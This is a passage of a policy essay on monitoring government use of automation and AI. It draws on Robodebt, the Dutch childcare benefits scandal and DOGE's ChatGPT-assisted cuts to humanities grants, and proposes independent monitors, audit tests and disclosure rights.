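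About four in five of the scheme's reviews came after newspapers had exposed it. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the scheme carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. Many reviews ended without a debt, but if the Ombudsman had reported that averaging was probably unlawful, several hundred thousand people might have been spared a demand for proof of old earnings.

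### Conflict of interest at the two departments

Robodebt is unusually good evidence that a government with a stake in automation will distort what it tells a monitor. Incapacity can't explain why Social Services didn't give the Ombudsman the advice, because the department had it in writing and its lawyers knew the Ombudsman's request covered it.

Deliberate dishonesty was probably less common than the royal commission suggested. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, which in Australian law covers dishonesty without bribery. One was the manager who misled colleagues in 2015, and the other was Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services who intentionally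 misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including the former head of Human Services. It referred no one to prosecutors because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal trial.

Much of the concealment involved no lies. Kristin Lumley, an official at Social Services, had worried about the scheme's legality since early 2017, but managers declined a request for outside legal advice. In 2018 the department finally consulted a law firm, which advised in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department paid the firm but never acted on the draft or had it finalised. Human Services likewise paid the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers for a report on the scheme's problems but never took delivery of it. Officials who leave damaging documents unfinished or undelivered may never have to lie to a monitor, because the documents don't formally exist.

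### How the courts ended Robodebt

Several other bodies had a chance to stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, ruled in one recipient's case in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services recalculated that person's debt, did not appeal and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't cite them. An appeal would have made the argument public. The Information Commissioner, who had A$4.7 million over four years to oversee some of the government's welfare data-matching, chose a form of assessment that gave no power to compel documents.

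In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt, aiming to reduce it to zero and end the case before a judge could rule. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, told it that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the Amato case in November 2019, and the court declared her debt invalid.

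The government later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the debts of those who hadn't paid. The royal commission began only after an election in May 2022 brought in a new government, which had a strong incentive to investigate its predecessor. The commission reported in July 2023, more than eight years after the lawyers' warning.

Lawsuits are a haphazard way to monitor automated decisions. Someone has to know that a decision is wrong and be able to bear the strain of suing, and the government can often end the case by giving that person what they want. But Amato's lawyers got an answer on legality that the Ombudsman had twice failed to get, because a judge would have ruled on the question if the government hadn't conceded.

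### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software probably did less of the harm in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay a share themselves. The tax office read the law strictly, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the entire year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't document a payment of €200 might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or harshly pursued for repayment, and many fell deeply into debt.

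People, not a model, decided to stop the benefits of the families who first drew attention. In 2014 a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing what each family had done wrong.

The tax office also used a risk classification model, trained on past files, to score applications. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials received no explanation of the scores, so they had to look for problems without knowing why an application had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model therefore influenced who had to prove their entitlement, while the law and the officials applying it determined how much a family could lose. Under a milder repayment rule,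 the same biased model would still have caused unfair checks but would have ruined far fewer families.

Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, protested soon after the payments stopped. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. Managers didn't act on the memo, and it became public only in late 2020.

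The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion within months. His August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), covered 232 of the families, called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The government did not agree to pay until late 2019. Australia's ombudsman had failed to reach the right conclusion about Robodebt in the same year as the Dutch report, but victims in both countries waited more than two years for the government to give way.

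Journalists and members of parliament supplied the pressure that the Ombudsman lacked. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018. In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding documents. Omtzigt's own party was in government, so he showed more independence than Vermeule would expect. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax office and ministers, as well as the parliament that had passed the law and the judges who had upheld it. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

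The public learned about the model later than it learned about the families' treatment. Families could see that their payments had stopped, but not that a model's score had sent their files to an official for review. The Dutch data protection authority, which is independent of the tax office, investigated after press reports about the tax office's use of nationality. In July 2020 it found that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office had removed nationality from the model 21 months earlier, in October 2018. In 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, which taxpayers would ultimately pay.

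### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, writers and cultural organisations. In April 2025 it terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The grant holders knew at once that they had lost their funding, but they didn't know how the government had chosen which grants to terminate.

DOGE took over the choice of which NEH grants to cut. SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*, a legal commentary, describes how DOGE officials bypassed the NEH's usual review process and had Biden-era grants checked for links to diversity programmes, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, ran hundreds of grant descriptions through ChatGPT, according to International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. DOGE's staff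 also used keywords, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). They acknowledged that they had not examined any of the applications, CBS News reported. They therefore had less information than HUD's lawyers, who at least had the text of each regulation.

Two groups sued, one led by the American Council of Learned Societies and the other by the Authors Guild. US lawsuits normally include discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. According to *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), by the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, these documents and depositions revealed what DOGE's staff had done. The plaintiffs set out the evidence in March 2026, when they asked for a judgment without a trial. Outsiders learned about SweetREX from a freedom-of-information request,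 which the government could answer with blank slides, but in this lawsuit Fox and his colleagues had to answer lawyers' questions.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. She held that the grant terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The Authors Guild (2026) says the order reinstates every grant. The ruling is a trial court's judgment, so it doesn't bind judges in other cases about DOGE's cuts.

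The government had argued that ChatGPT, not its officials, classified the grants. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". Agencies can avoid the safeguards for high-impact AI by arguing the opposite, that an official made the decision. A monitor should therefore be wary of any official account of who decided.

McMahon's answer settles who was legally responsible, but not how much the software influenced the result. DOGE's staff may have terminated nearly every grant that ChatGPT flagged, or they may have used its answers to justify cuts they had already chosen. The terminations would have been just as unlawful if the staff had used only a keyword search. ChatGPT may have mattered mainly because it let a few people without expertise in the humanities quickly produce a reason for each of hundreds of cuts.

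### How long exposure took

| Case | First known warning | Public exposure | Delay | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014, from government lawyers | December 2016 | 2 years | Benefit recipients, journalists and a member of parliament |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014, from parents | August 2017 | About 3 years | National Ombudsman, followed by journalists and members of parliament |
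| Humanities grants | April 2025, from grant holders | March 2026, for ChatGPT's role | 11 months | Plaintiffs, through court-ordered evidence |

These delays depend heavily on which events mark their start and end. Robodebt was exposed only three months after its full launch, but outsiders did not see the 2014 legal advice until about eight years after it was given. The Dutch delay falls to five months if it is measured from Palmen's memo instead of the parents' protests.

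How long it took to change course after a failure was exposed is at least as revealing as who discovered it. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers exposed it, and the Dutch families waited more than two years after the Ombudsman's report. The humanities plaintiffs had a ruling two months after they filed their evidence. They also had support from national organisations and lawyers, and a letter that stated exactly what they had lost. Many Robodebt recipients couldn't work out from their debt notices how the department had calculated the sum.

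In both benefits cases, insiders had written evidence of a problem well before the government acted, but they failed to persuade their superiors. An independent monitor with a right to see internal legal advice could have found the Australian warning in 2015, before the first debt letter went out, but only if it knew the advice existed or had the right to search for it. Australia's Ombudsman had to guess what to ask for and was lucky that one department revealed what the other had withheld.

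### Failures that leave no victim

Studies of scandals include only the failures that somebody discovered. One resulting bias is that reported delays before discovery are too short, because cases that stay hidden for 20 years aren't in the table yet. Suppose ten failures begin in the same year, and five come to light within three years, three after a decade and two never. A researcher who counts cases five years after they began finds only the first five and concludes that governments' failures surface within three years.

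Case reports of scandals also miss the occasions when governments correct themselves. If ministers had listened to the lawyers in 2014, nobody outside the two departments would have heard of Robodebt, and it would have been a success for internal review. There may be many such successes, so case reports can show how self-monitoring fails but not how often. They probably also exaggerate the importance of courts and journalists, who publish what they find, compared with auditors who get a fault fixed quietly.

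A more serious problem for judging the loss of human influence is that all three failures broke an identifiable rule, while no law sets how often a caseworker must disagree with a draft. Benefits law required the use of actual fortnightly income, equality law prohibited the use of nationality, and the US Constitution protects speech. People affected by each failure also received letters that gave them reason to complain.

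Every decision might be lawful in the benefits office whose caseworkers change two of every 1,000 drafts. An applicant who would once have persuaded a sympathetic official can't know that the outcome would have been different. A US federal court wouldn't hear a case about that difference, because plaintiffs must show a concrete injury. The caseworkers could complain, but they may welcome the lighter work, and recent hires have never done the job any other way.

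Robodebt shows how easily such a change can escape notice. The scheme invented debts, and it took compliance officers out of most decisions about whether a debt existed. All the lawsuits, refunds and inquiries followed from the invented debts. If the Australian parliament had made averaging lawful in 2015 by passing the amendment the lawyers said was necessary, recipients would have had no case in the Federal Court. The officers would still have lost the work of opening files, calling recipients and writing to employers, but no court would have had a reason to examine that loss.

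## Existing and proposed independent monitors

Courts are unlikely to notice when an office lawfully replaces its caseworkers' judgement with software, so some other body would have to. Auditors, inspectors and data protection authorities already examine how governments use AI. Whether any of them could also track a gradual loss of human influence depends on its independence and mandate.

Suppose a parliament asks an auditor to find out how often the benefits office's caseworkers change AI drafts, and whether they catch the bad ones. To do this independently, the auditor would need:

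- **Secure appointment:** the benefits minister doesn't choose the auditor and can't dismiss them over an unwelcome finding.
- **A protected budget:** the ministry can't end the work by cutting its funding.
- **Access to systems and logs:** the auditor can search the drafting software's records without having to guess which document to request.
- **A right to publish:** the ministry may point out mistakes in a report but can't rewrite or delay it.
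- **Technical staff:** the auditor employs people who can run the software on old cases and plant faulty drafts.
- **No duty to promote AI:** nobody judges the auditor by how many tools the ministry launches.

A monitor can have most of these and still fail. Australia's ombudsman, for example, could compel documents but let a department persuade it to drop its doubts.

### How existing bodies compare

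In the United States, GAO audits the whole executive branch and inspectors general each watch one agency. Since January 2023, the Dutch data protection authority has had a unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law inside EU institutions, also supervises their AI under the AI Act of 2024. Researchers, journalists and campaigners do similar work outside the state.

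| | GAO | US inspectors general | Dutch data protection authority | EDPS | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President and Senate, for 15 years | President and Senate, or agency head | Dutch government, for a fixed term | European Parliament and EU governments, for five years | Not needed |
| Removal | Congress only | President or agency head, with notice to Congress | Only for serious misconduct or unfitness | EU Court of Justice only | The state can't remove them |
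| Budget | Set by Congress | Set by Congress, usually within the agency's budget | Through the justice ministry | Own section of the EU budget | Donors, universities and readers |
| Access | Wide right to agency records | All the agency's records, with a few exceptions | Can demand personal data and enter premises | Similar, plus technical documents on high-risk AI | Public records, lawsuits and leaks |
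| Right to publish | Yes | Yes, except secret material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical staff | A dedicated science and technology team | Varies by agency | Small specialist unit | Small specialist unit | Varies |
| Duty to promote AI | No | No | No | No, but may help institutions test new AI | No |
| Covers cumulative delegation | Could, but has no duty to | Could, within one agency | Partly, through surveys of risks | Mainly checks individual systems | If they choose to |

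None of these bodies is required to measure how much influence people have lost across a whole government. GAO has the most freedom to try, because it can evaluate almost any federal programme on its own initiative or at the request of a congressional committee. A committee could therefore request a 500-file test at several agencies without new legislation. An inspector general could run the same test at one agency, but nobody would be responsible for combining the results across agencies.

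The Dutch unit comes closest to monitoring delegation as a whole. The government created it after the childcare benefits scandal and planned to raise its funding from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million in 2026. Its regular surveys describe the risks of AI and algorithms in the public and private sectors but don't measure how much influence officials still have over decisions. The authority's powers to investigate and fine cover less than the surveys do, because they come from privacy law, which applies only to personal data. A Dutch version of SweetREX, which read regulations and statutes, would process hardly any personal data.

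In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and has no special powers over AI, asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433, of which only about 20 (5 per cent) appeared in the public register of algorithms, which was not yet compulsory. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The auditors relied on what the organisations told them, so the true number may be higher.

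The EDPS has stronger powers over individual systems. The AI Act classes software that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk, which brings duties to test it and keep records. But the Act exempts some listed systems if they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because they only prepare a file. An institution could argue, as under the American principal-basis test, that a drafting tool only helps the official who decides. The EDPS can fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited kind of AI, but the money goes back into the EU budget.

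Appointments can also weaken an otherwise well-protected office. In January 2025 the responsible committee of the European Parliament preferred a European Commission official as the next European Data Protection Supervisor, while national governments preferred the incumbent. Critics objected that the official would be supervising his former employer.

Outside monitors don't have to fear a government employer, and they uncovered much of what the public knows about DOGE's tools. But they depend on what the government releases, as with the blank SweetREX slides. A campaign group also can't insert faulty drafts into a ministry's work to test whether staff notice the errors.

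### The dismissal of US inspectors general

The White House dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term. The two-sentence dismissal email cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*. Agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings. A president may dismiss an inspector general, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons.

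Eight of the inspectors sued, including those at the VA and the SBA. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes agreed that Trump had neither notified Congress nor justified the removals, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that she called the violation "obvious". But she refused to reinstate the inspectors. She found that they had not suffered irreparable harm, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again after 30 days. The notice rule could therefore delay a dismissal by a month but not prevent one. Reyes postponed the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to remove officials, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in July 2026.

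Trump had already dismissed the VA's inspector general when senators asked that office to investigate AI's part in cancelling contracts. To fill the post, he nominated Cheryl Mason, who had been advising the VA's secretary. That role gives critics of the contract cuts a reason to doubt a favourable report, though it doesn't show that she would protect the secretary.

*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and the administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19 per cent since the end of 2024. The offices were also publishing fewer oversight reports, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer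 oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages as well as firings.

Congress is divided over what to do next. One bill would abolish the inspectors' council. Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026) opposes the bill. In *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026), former leaders of the council recommend reforming it to protect the inspectors' independence.

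An inspector general's remaining staff can still produce awkward findings after their leader is dismissed. The SBA's inspector general was removed in the January dismissals, yet in September 2026 the office reported that the agency had left a fraud-detection pilot out of its AI inventory. Career auditors can keep working under a leader whose job is insecure, but outsiders won't know which investigations that leader decided not to start.

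### What *Trump v. Slaughter* allows

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress can't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, from dismissal without cause. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. It did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint.

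The ruling might not apply to a new American monitor. The Court explained that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, as the FTC does when it issues binding rules or sues a company. A monitor that only measured how federal offices use AI would not act against private parties in this way. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so a president could still dismiss the monitor's members, who could then spend years in court arguing that the ruling doesn't cover them.

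The Congressional Research Service describes other ways for Congress to limit a president's control of a commission. Congress could require a minimum number of members for the commission to act, or a supermajority that includes members from the other party. Both requirements might suit an agency that issues rules, because they make it harder to act without broad support, but they could harm a monitor. A president could stop it from acting by dismissing enough members, and a minority could block an embarrassing report. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism surveillance, leaving it without the quorum it needed to issue new reports as a board.

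Congress can avoid the president's power of removal by placing a monitor in the legislative branch, where GAO is. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A legislative monitor therefore can't order the benefits office to switch off its software, but it can publish findings about the office, which is all a monitor has to do.

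### Who will lead and fund GAO

The head of GAO, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Congress can end the term early by impeachment, or by a joint resolution on limited grounds, but the president can't. This makes the comptroller general much harder to dismiss than an inspector general and makes each appointment matter more.

Gene Dodaro's term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since. Under a 1980 law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president. Republican leaders skipped the commission's deliberations in November 2026 (Krawzak, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, 2026). Members of Congress had 24 hours to suggest names, while the previous search had taken more than a year (Heckman, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO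 leader*, 2026). A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, 2026).

On 16 November, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to head GAO. OMB writes the rules for the AI inventories, so GAO under Ueland would audit a reporting system that his former office runs. Krawzak (2026) reports in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* that GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding funds that Congress approved. OMB's director, Russ Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan", and the administration argues that GAO has no authority over the executive branch.

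Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and promised to oversee the administration (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). Knowing how OMB operates could help an auditor, and Ueland has also spent much of his career working for the Senate, including four years as the Budget Committee's Republican staff director. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, pointed out that Democrats and Republicans had submitted separate lists last time. But their commission had interviewed about 20 candidates by then. After a similar disagreement in the 1990s, President Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and Clinton's own.

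By 1 December a Senate committee had advanced Ueland's nomination. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, had kept it out of a group vote on several nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). Democrats take control in January and would have more say if the current Senate doesn't confirm Ueland. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, promised a bipartisan selection process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

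GAO's funding is just as uncertain. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that Senate Republicans proposed $860 million for GAO for the 2027 fiscal year, an increase of almost 6 per cent. In May the House Appropriations Committee backed a 25 per cent cut, which would leave GAO with about $610 million. The House version would also require the comptroller general to get specific permission from Congress before suing over withheld funds. Temporary funding for the government expires on 11 December, and Congress may simply extend it.

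Agencies can also resist an audit even if GAO's leadership and budget stay intact. In November 2026 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, rebuffed a GAO review of plans to relocate staff and called its findings a partisan attack, Government Executive reported. GAO could not establish what planning had gone into the moves. An agency that refused to hand over its AI logs could leave a similar gap in a study of human influence.

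### Separating nuclear promotion from safety

Congress has previously separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. In 1954 it gave the Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, the tasks of encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics argued that the commission was playing down risks so that the industry could grow, and some of its own researchers publicly doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work.

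A 1974 law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC inherited many of its predecessor's staff and rules. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Similarly, if the chief AI officer's inventory moved to another office, the reporting line could change long before the habits of the people who maintain it.

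The separation between regulating an industry and promoting it may also weaken, because a government that wants faster growth can press the regulator to help without formally merging the two roles again. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

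The 1974 reform is an imperfect precedent for AI because it mostly dealt with private power stations. The Department of Energy continued to regulate safety at most of its own nuclear sites, including plants that made weapons. After serious safety and environmental problems at several of these plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board can inspect the department's sites and make public recommendations but can't order changes. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, normally within 45 days.

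That board is a closer model for a monitor of government AI. Congress left decisions with the department but gave outsiders the right to inspect its work and get an answer. The department still issued an order in 2018 that restricted how its staff and contractors shared information with the board, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year. A ministry could similarly restrict an AI monitor's access by narrowing what counts as a finished record.

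### The case for a fourth branch

Constitutional scholars have proposed a more general answer to conflicts of interest at the top of a state. In *The New Fourth Branch* (2021), Mark Tushnet argues that legislatures, executives and courts can't reliably protect democracy on their own. He shares Vermeule's doubt that the branches will restrain one another when one party controls several of them. The conflict of interest is sharpest when politicians handle matters that affect their own hold on power, such as running elections or investigating corruption in their party. Tushnet therefore favours separate institutions for such tasks, including electoral commissions, anti-corruption agencies and auditors.

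In *Guarantor Institutions* (2021), the constitutional theorist Tarunabh Khaitan argues that some constitutional rules are not self-enforcing, because the people who could uphold them gain by breaking them. For each such rule, Khaitan proposes a specialised institution with the power to make the guarantee credible over a long time. The institution needs enough expertise and capacity to do its work, independence from anyone with an interest in defeating the rule, and accountability to those with an interest in upholding it.

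Human influence over government partly fits this description. The benefits minister gains from faster decisions and loses little if caseworkers stop thinking cases through, while each claimant has too little at stake to investigate. Under Khaitan's test, a monitor should be independent of the minister but answerable to opposition parties and claimants. For instance, appointing the monitor could require votes from both government and opposition.

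The theory fits monitors of delegation to AI less well because no constitution sets a minimum level of human influence. An electoral commission can check an election against rules about who may vote, but a monitor of delegation would have to decide what to count and how much loss of human influence is too much. Tushnet's argument also fits less well. Parties that lose power have good reason to complain about a rigged election, but an opposition that expects to govern soon may also like a civil service that needs fewer people. The conflict may then be more between politicians and citizens than between parties, so having all parties appoint the monitor would be a weaker protection.

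South Africa's experience shows that constitutional status can give a monitor room to act independently but can't ensure good judgement. Its 1996 constitution protects several institutions of this kind, including a Public Protector who investigates misconduct by officials. In 2014 Thuli Madonsela found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from public spending on his private home, and the Constitutional Court ruled two years later that Zuma and parliament had to act on her findings. Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, had the same legal protection, but courts repeatedly overturned her reports, and parliament removed her from office in 2023.

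A fourth branch would be hard to create in the United States. Amending the Constitution requires broad agreement that doesn't exist, and after *Slaughter*, an ordinary law can't reliably protect a body that exercises executive power. GAO is already close to the kind of auditor Tushnet describes. Other countries have more freedom to create a fourth branch.

### Rights to disclosure and appeal

A legislature could give people the right to find out when software has affected a decision about them, rather than create a monitor. Sanders and Schneier suggest in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) that France set the international standard with its Digital Republic Act of 2016. The law lets people request information about algorithms that automate administrative decisions and appeal to a human reviewer, and it requires authorities to notify those affected.

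In France, a person who receives a decision based on an algorithm can ask how, and to what degree, the algorithm contributed, which data it used, how it weighted them and what operations it carried out. This is relevant to delegation because a benefits claimant could learn from an honest answer whether software only sorted their file or effectively decided the claim. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been invalid if the authority fails to include the required notice.

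France's Constitutional Council also ruled in 2018 that an authority can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval, because officials must be able to explain the decision. This limit applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis, so an authority could avoid it by having an official sign off on the decision, the loophole that Green described.

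People have used French transparency rules to obtain information beyond their own files. A students' union asked for the criteria that universities used to rank applicants. It lost in the country's highest administrative court in 2019, but in 2020 the Constitutional Council required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and explain how far they had used algorithms. Campaigners also obtained code that France's family benefits agency had used to select claimants for checks. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the same administrative court to end this method of selection.

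Canada relies more on checks before a system goes into use. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them, so a department can't leave out a drafting tool merely because an official signs what it drafts. The department answers a standard questionnaire, which places the system in one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Sanders and Schneier add that the assessment requires consultation with some of those affected, and that Canada launched a registry of government AI in 2025.

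Canadians can't enforce all this the way the French can. The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the part of the cabinet that manages the public service, not a statute that gives individuals rights. Someone can ask a court to review an unfair decision, but a missing assessment won't necessarily win the case. Sanders and Schneier would also make agencies hold a public comment period and respond to the comments before using AI for sensitive purposes.

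They make a similar complaint about the American inventory, whose entries are often one sentence long. One entry lists Palantir software that scans grant applications for conflicts with the administration's priorities. The agency doesn't class the software as high-impact, so the agency has no duty to consult the public about it. A French-style right could help applicants who suspect that software rejected them, because it wouldn't depend on the agency first labeling the tool correctly.

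People's rights to ask how AI was used in their own cases reveal little about cumulative delegation. Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions, and 100 people ask what the AI contributed. Most of the 100 will have lost their claims, and people with lawyers will probably ask more often than those without. The answers they receive can reveal a serious fault but can't show what happened in the other 9,900 cases. And when DOGE uses software to choose rules for repeal, there is no individual decision for people to challenge.

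A disclosure duty would be more useful to a monitor if the office had to record the AI's contribution to every decision, whether or not anyone asked. Claimants could check the entries for their own cases, and a false entry could be exposed in court. The monitor could then add up the records and test a random sample. This combination would cost the office more than answering occasional requests, but it would make both the individual right and the overall count more reliable.

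### Objections to a new monitor

A monitor can itself be careless or biased, and appointing another body to watch each monitor could go on without end. GAO found flaws in the system for overseeing inspectors general, as Newhouse reported in June 2026. A practical way to avoid an endless chain of monitors is to let several bodies check the same evidence. If a monitor publishes its methods and lets universities examine anonymised files, outsiders could catch errors before a superior notices them. Privacy will limit how much the monitor can release, especially in disability cases, so some checking would have to take place in secure rooms.

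Critics may also object that unelected experts would be second-guessing an elected government. This is partly true, because choosing and interpreting a measure involves judgement. Parliament could limit the monitor's discretion by approving the questions in advance. Ministers could still delegate more to AI after reading the results, and voters would know more about that decision.

Suppliers as well as ministers could capture a monitor. People who understand government AI often hope to work for the companies that sell it, and a small monitor may need those companies' cooperation to inspect a system. Long bans on changing jobs would discourage scarce engineers from joining the monitor. Publishing meetings, disclosing financial interests and rotating staff between agencies would deter fewer of them, though the NRC's early years suggest that sympathy with an industry can persist after formal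 separation.

The objection about duplication is stronger, at least in the United States. GAO already has wide access, technical staff and about 3,000 employees. If it ran the 500-file test on 100 AI systems a year, at 30 minutes a file, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 people working full-time. Designing the tests and analysing the results could double that to about 30 people, or 1% of GAO's staff. A new agency would need its own leadership, lawyers and security systems before it tested anything. The case for a new agency would be stronger if GAO lost its independence, but the politicians who had weakened GAO would be unlikely to protect its replacement.

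Even an independent monitor needs evidence that the agency didn't select. GAO had difficulty tracing AI at the IRS even with access to internal lists. A law could require the software to send the monitor a protected copy of its log, so that officials couldn't delete embarrassing drafts. Purchasing contracts could give the monitor the same access to the supplier's records. Logs still wouldn't record caseworkers' use of free chatbots, so the monitor would also need anonymous staff surveys.

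Monitors would probably need AI to read the large volume of records. Some oversight already uses AI. Washington, DC and California held public consultations on government AI using AI platforms, according to Sanders and Schneier. Only a few companies supply the most capable models, so a monitor and the benefits office it checks could end up using the same one. The monitor may then miss the mistakes it is looking for.

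A monitor that uses an AI model to check decisions will miss more errors if the model shares the office's blind spots. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong. A checking model with different weaknesses might find 400 of them, so the monitor would report an error rate of 4 per cent. A model with the same blind spots might find only 100, and the monitor would report 1 per cent. Buying the checking model from another company may help, but two companies' models can make similar mistakes if they were trained on similar data.

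To detect this, the monitor could ask experienced people to check 500 randomly chosen files without AI. If they catch every error, they should find about 25. If the checking model finds only five in the same files, the monitor knows that the error rate it published is far too low. The test works only while the monitor can hire people who know how to decide a claim without AI, and hiring them will become harder if benefits offices stop training them.
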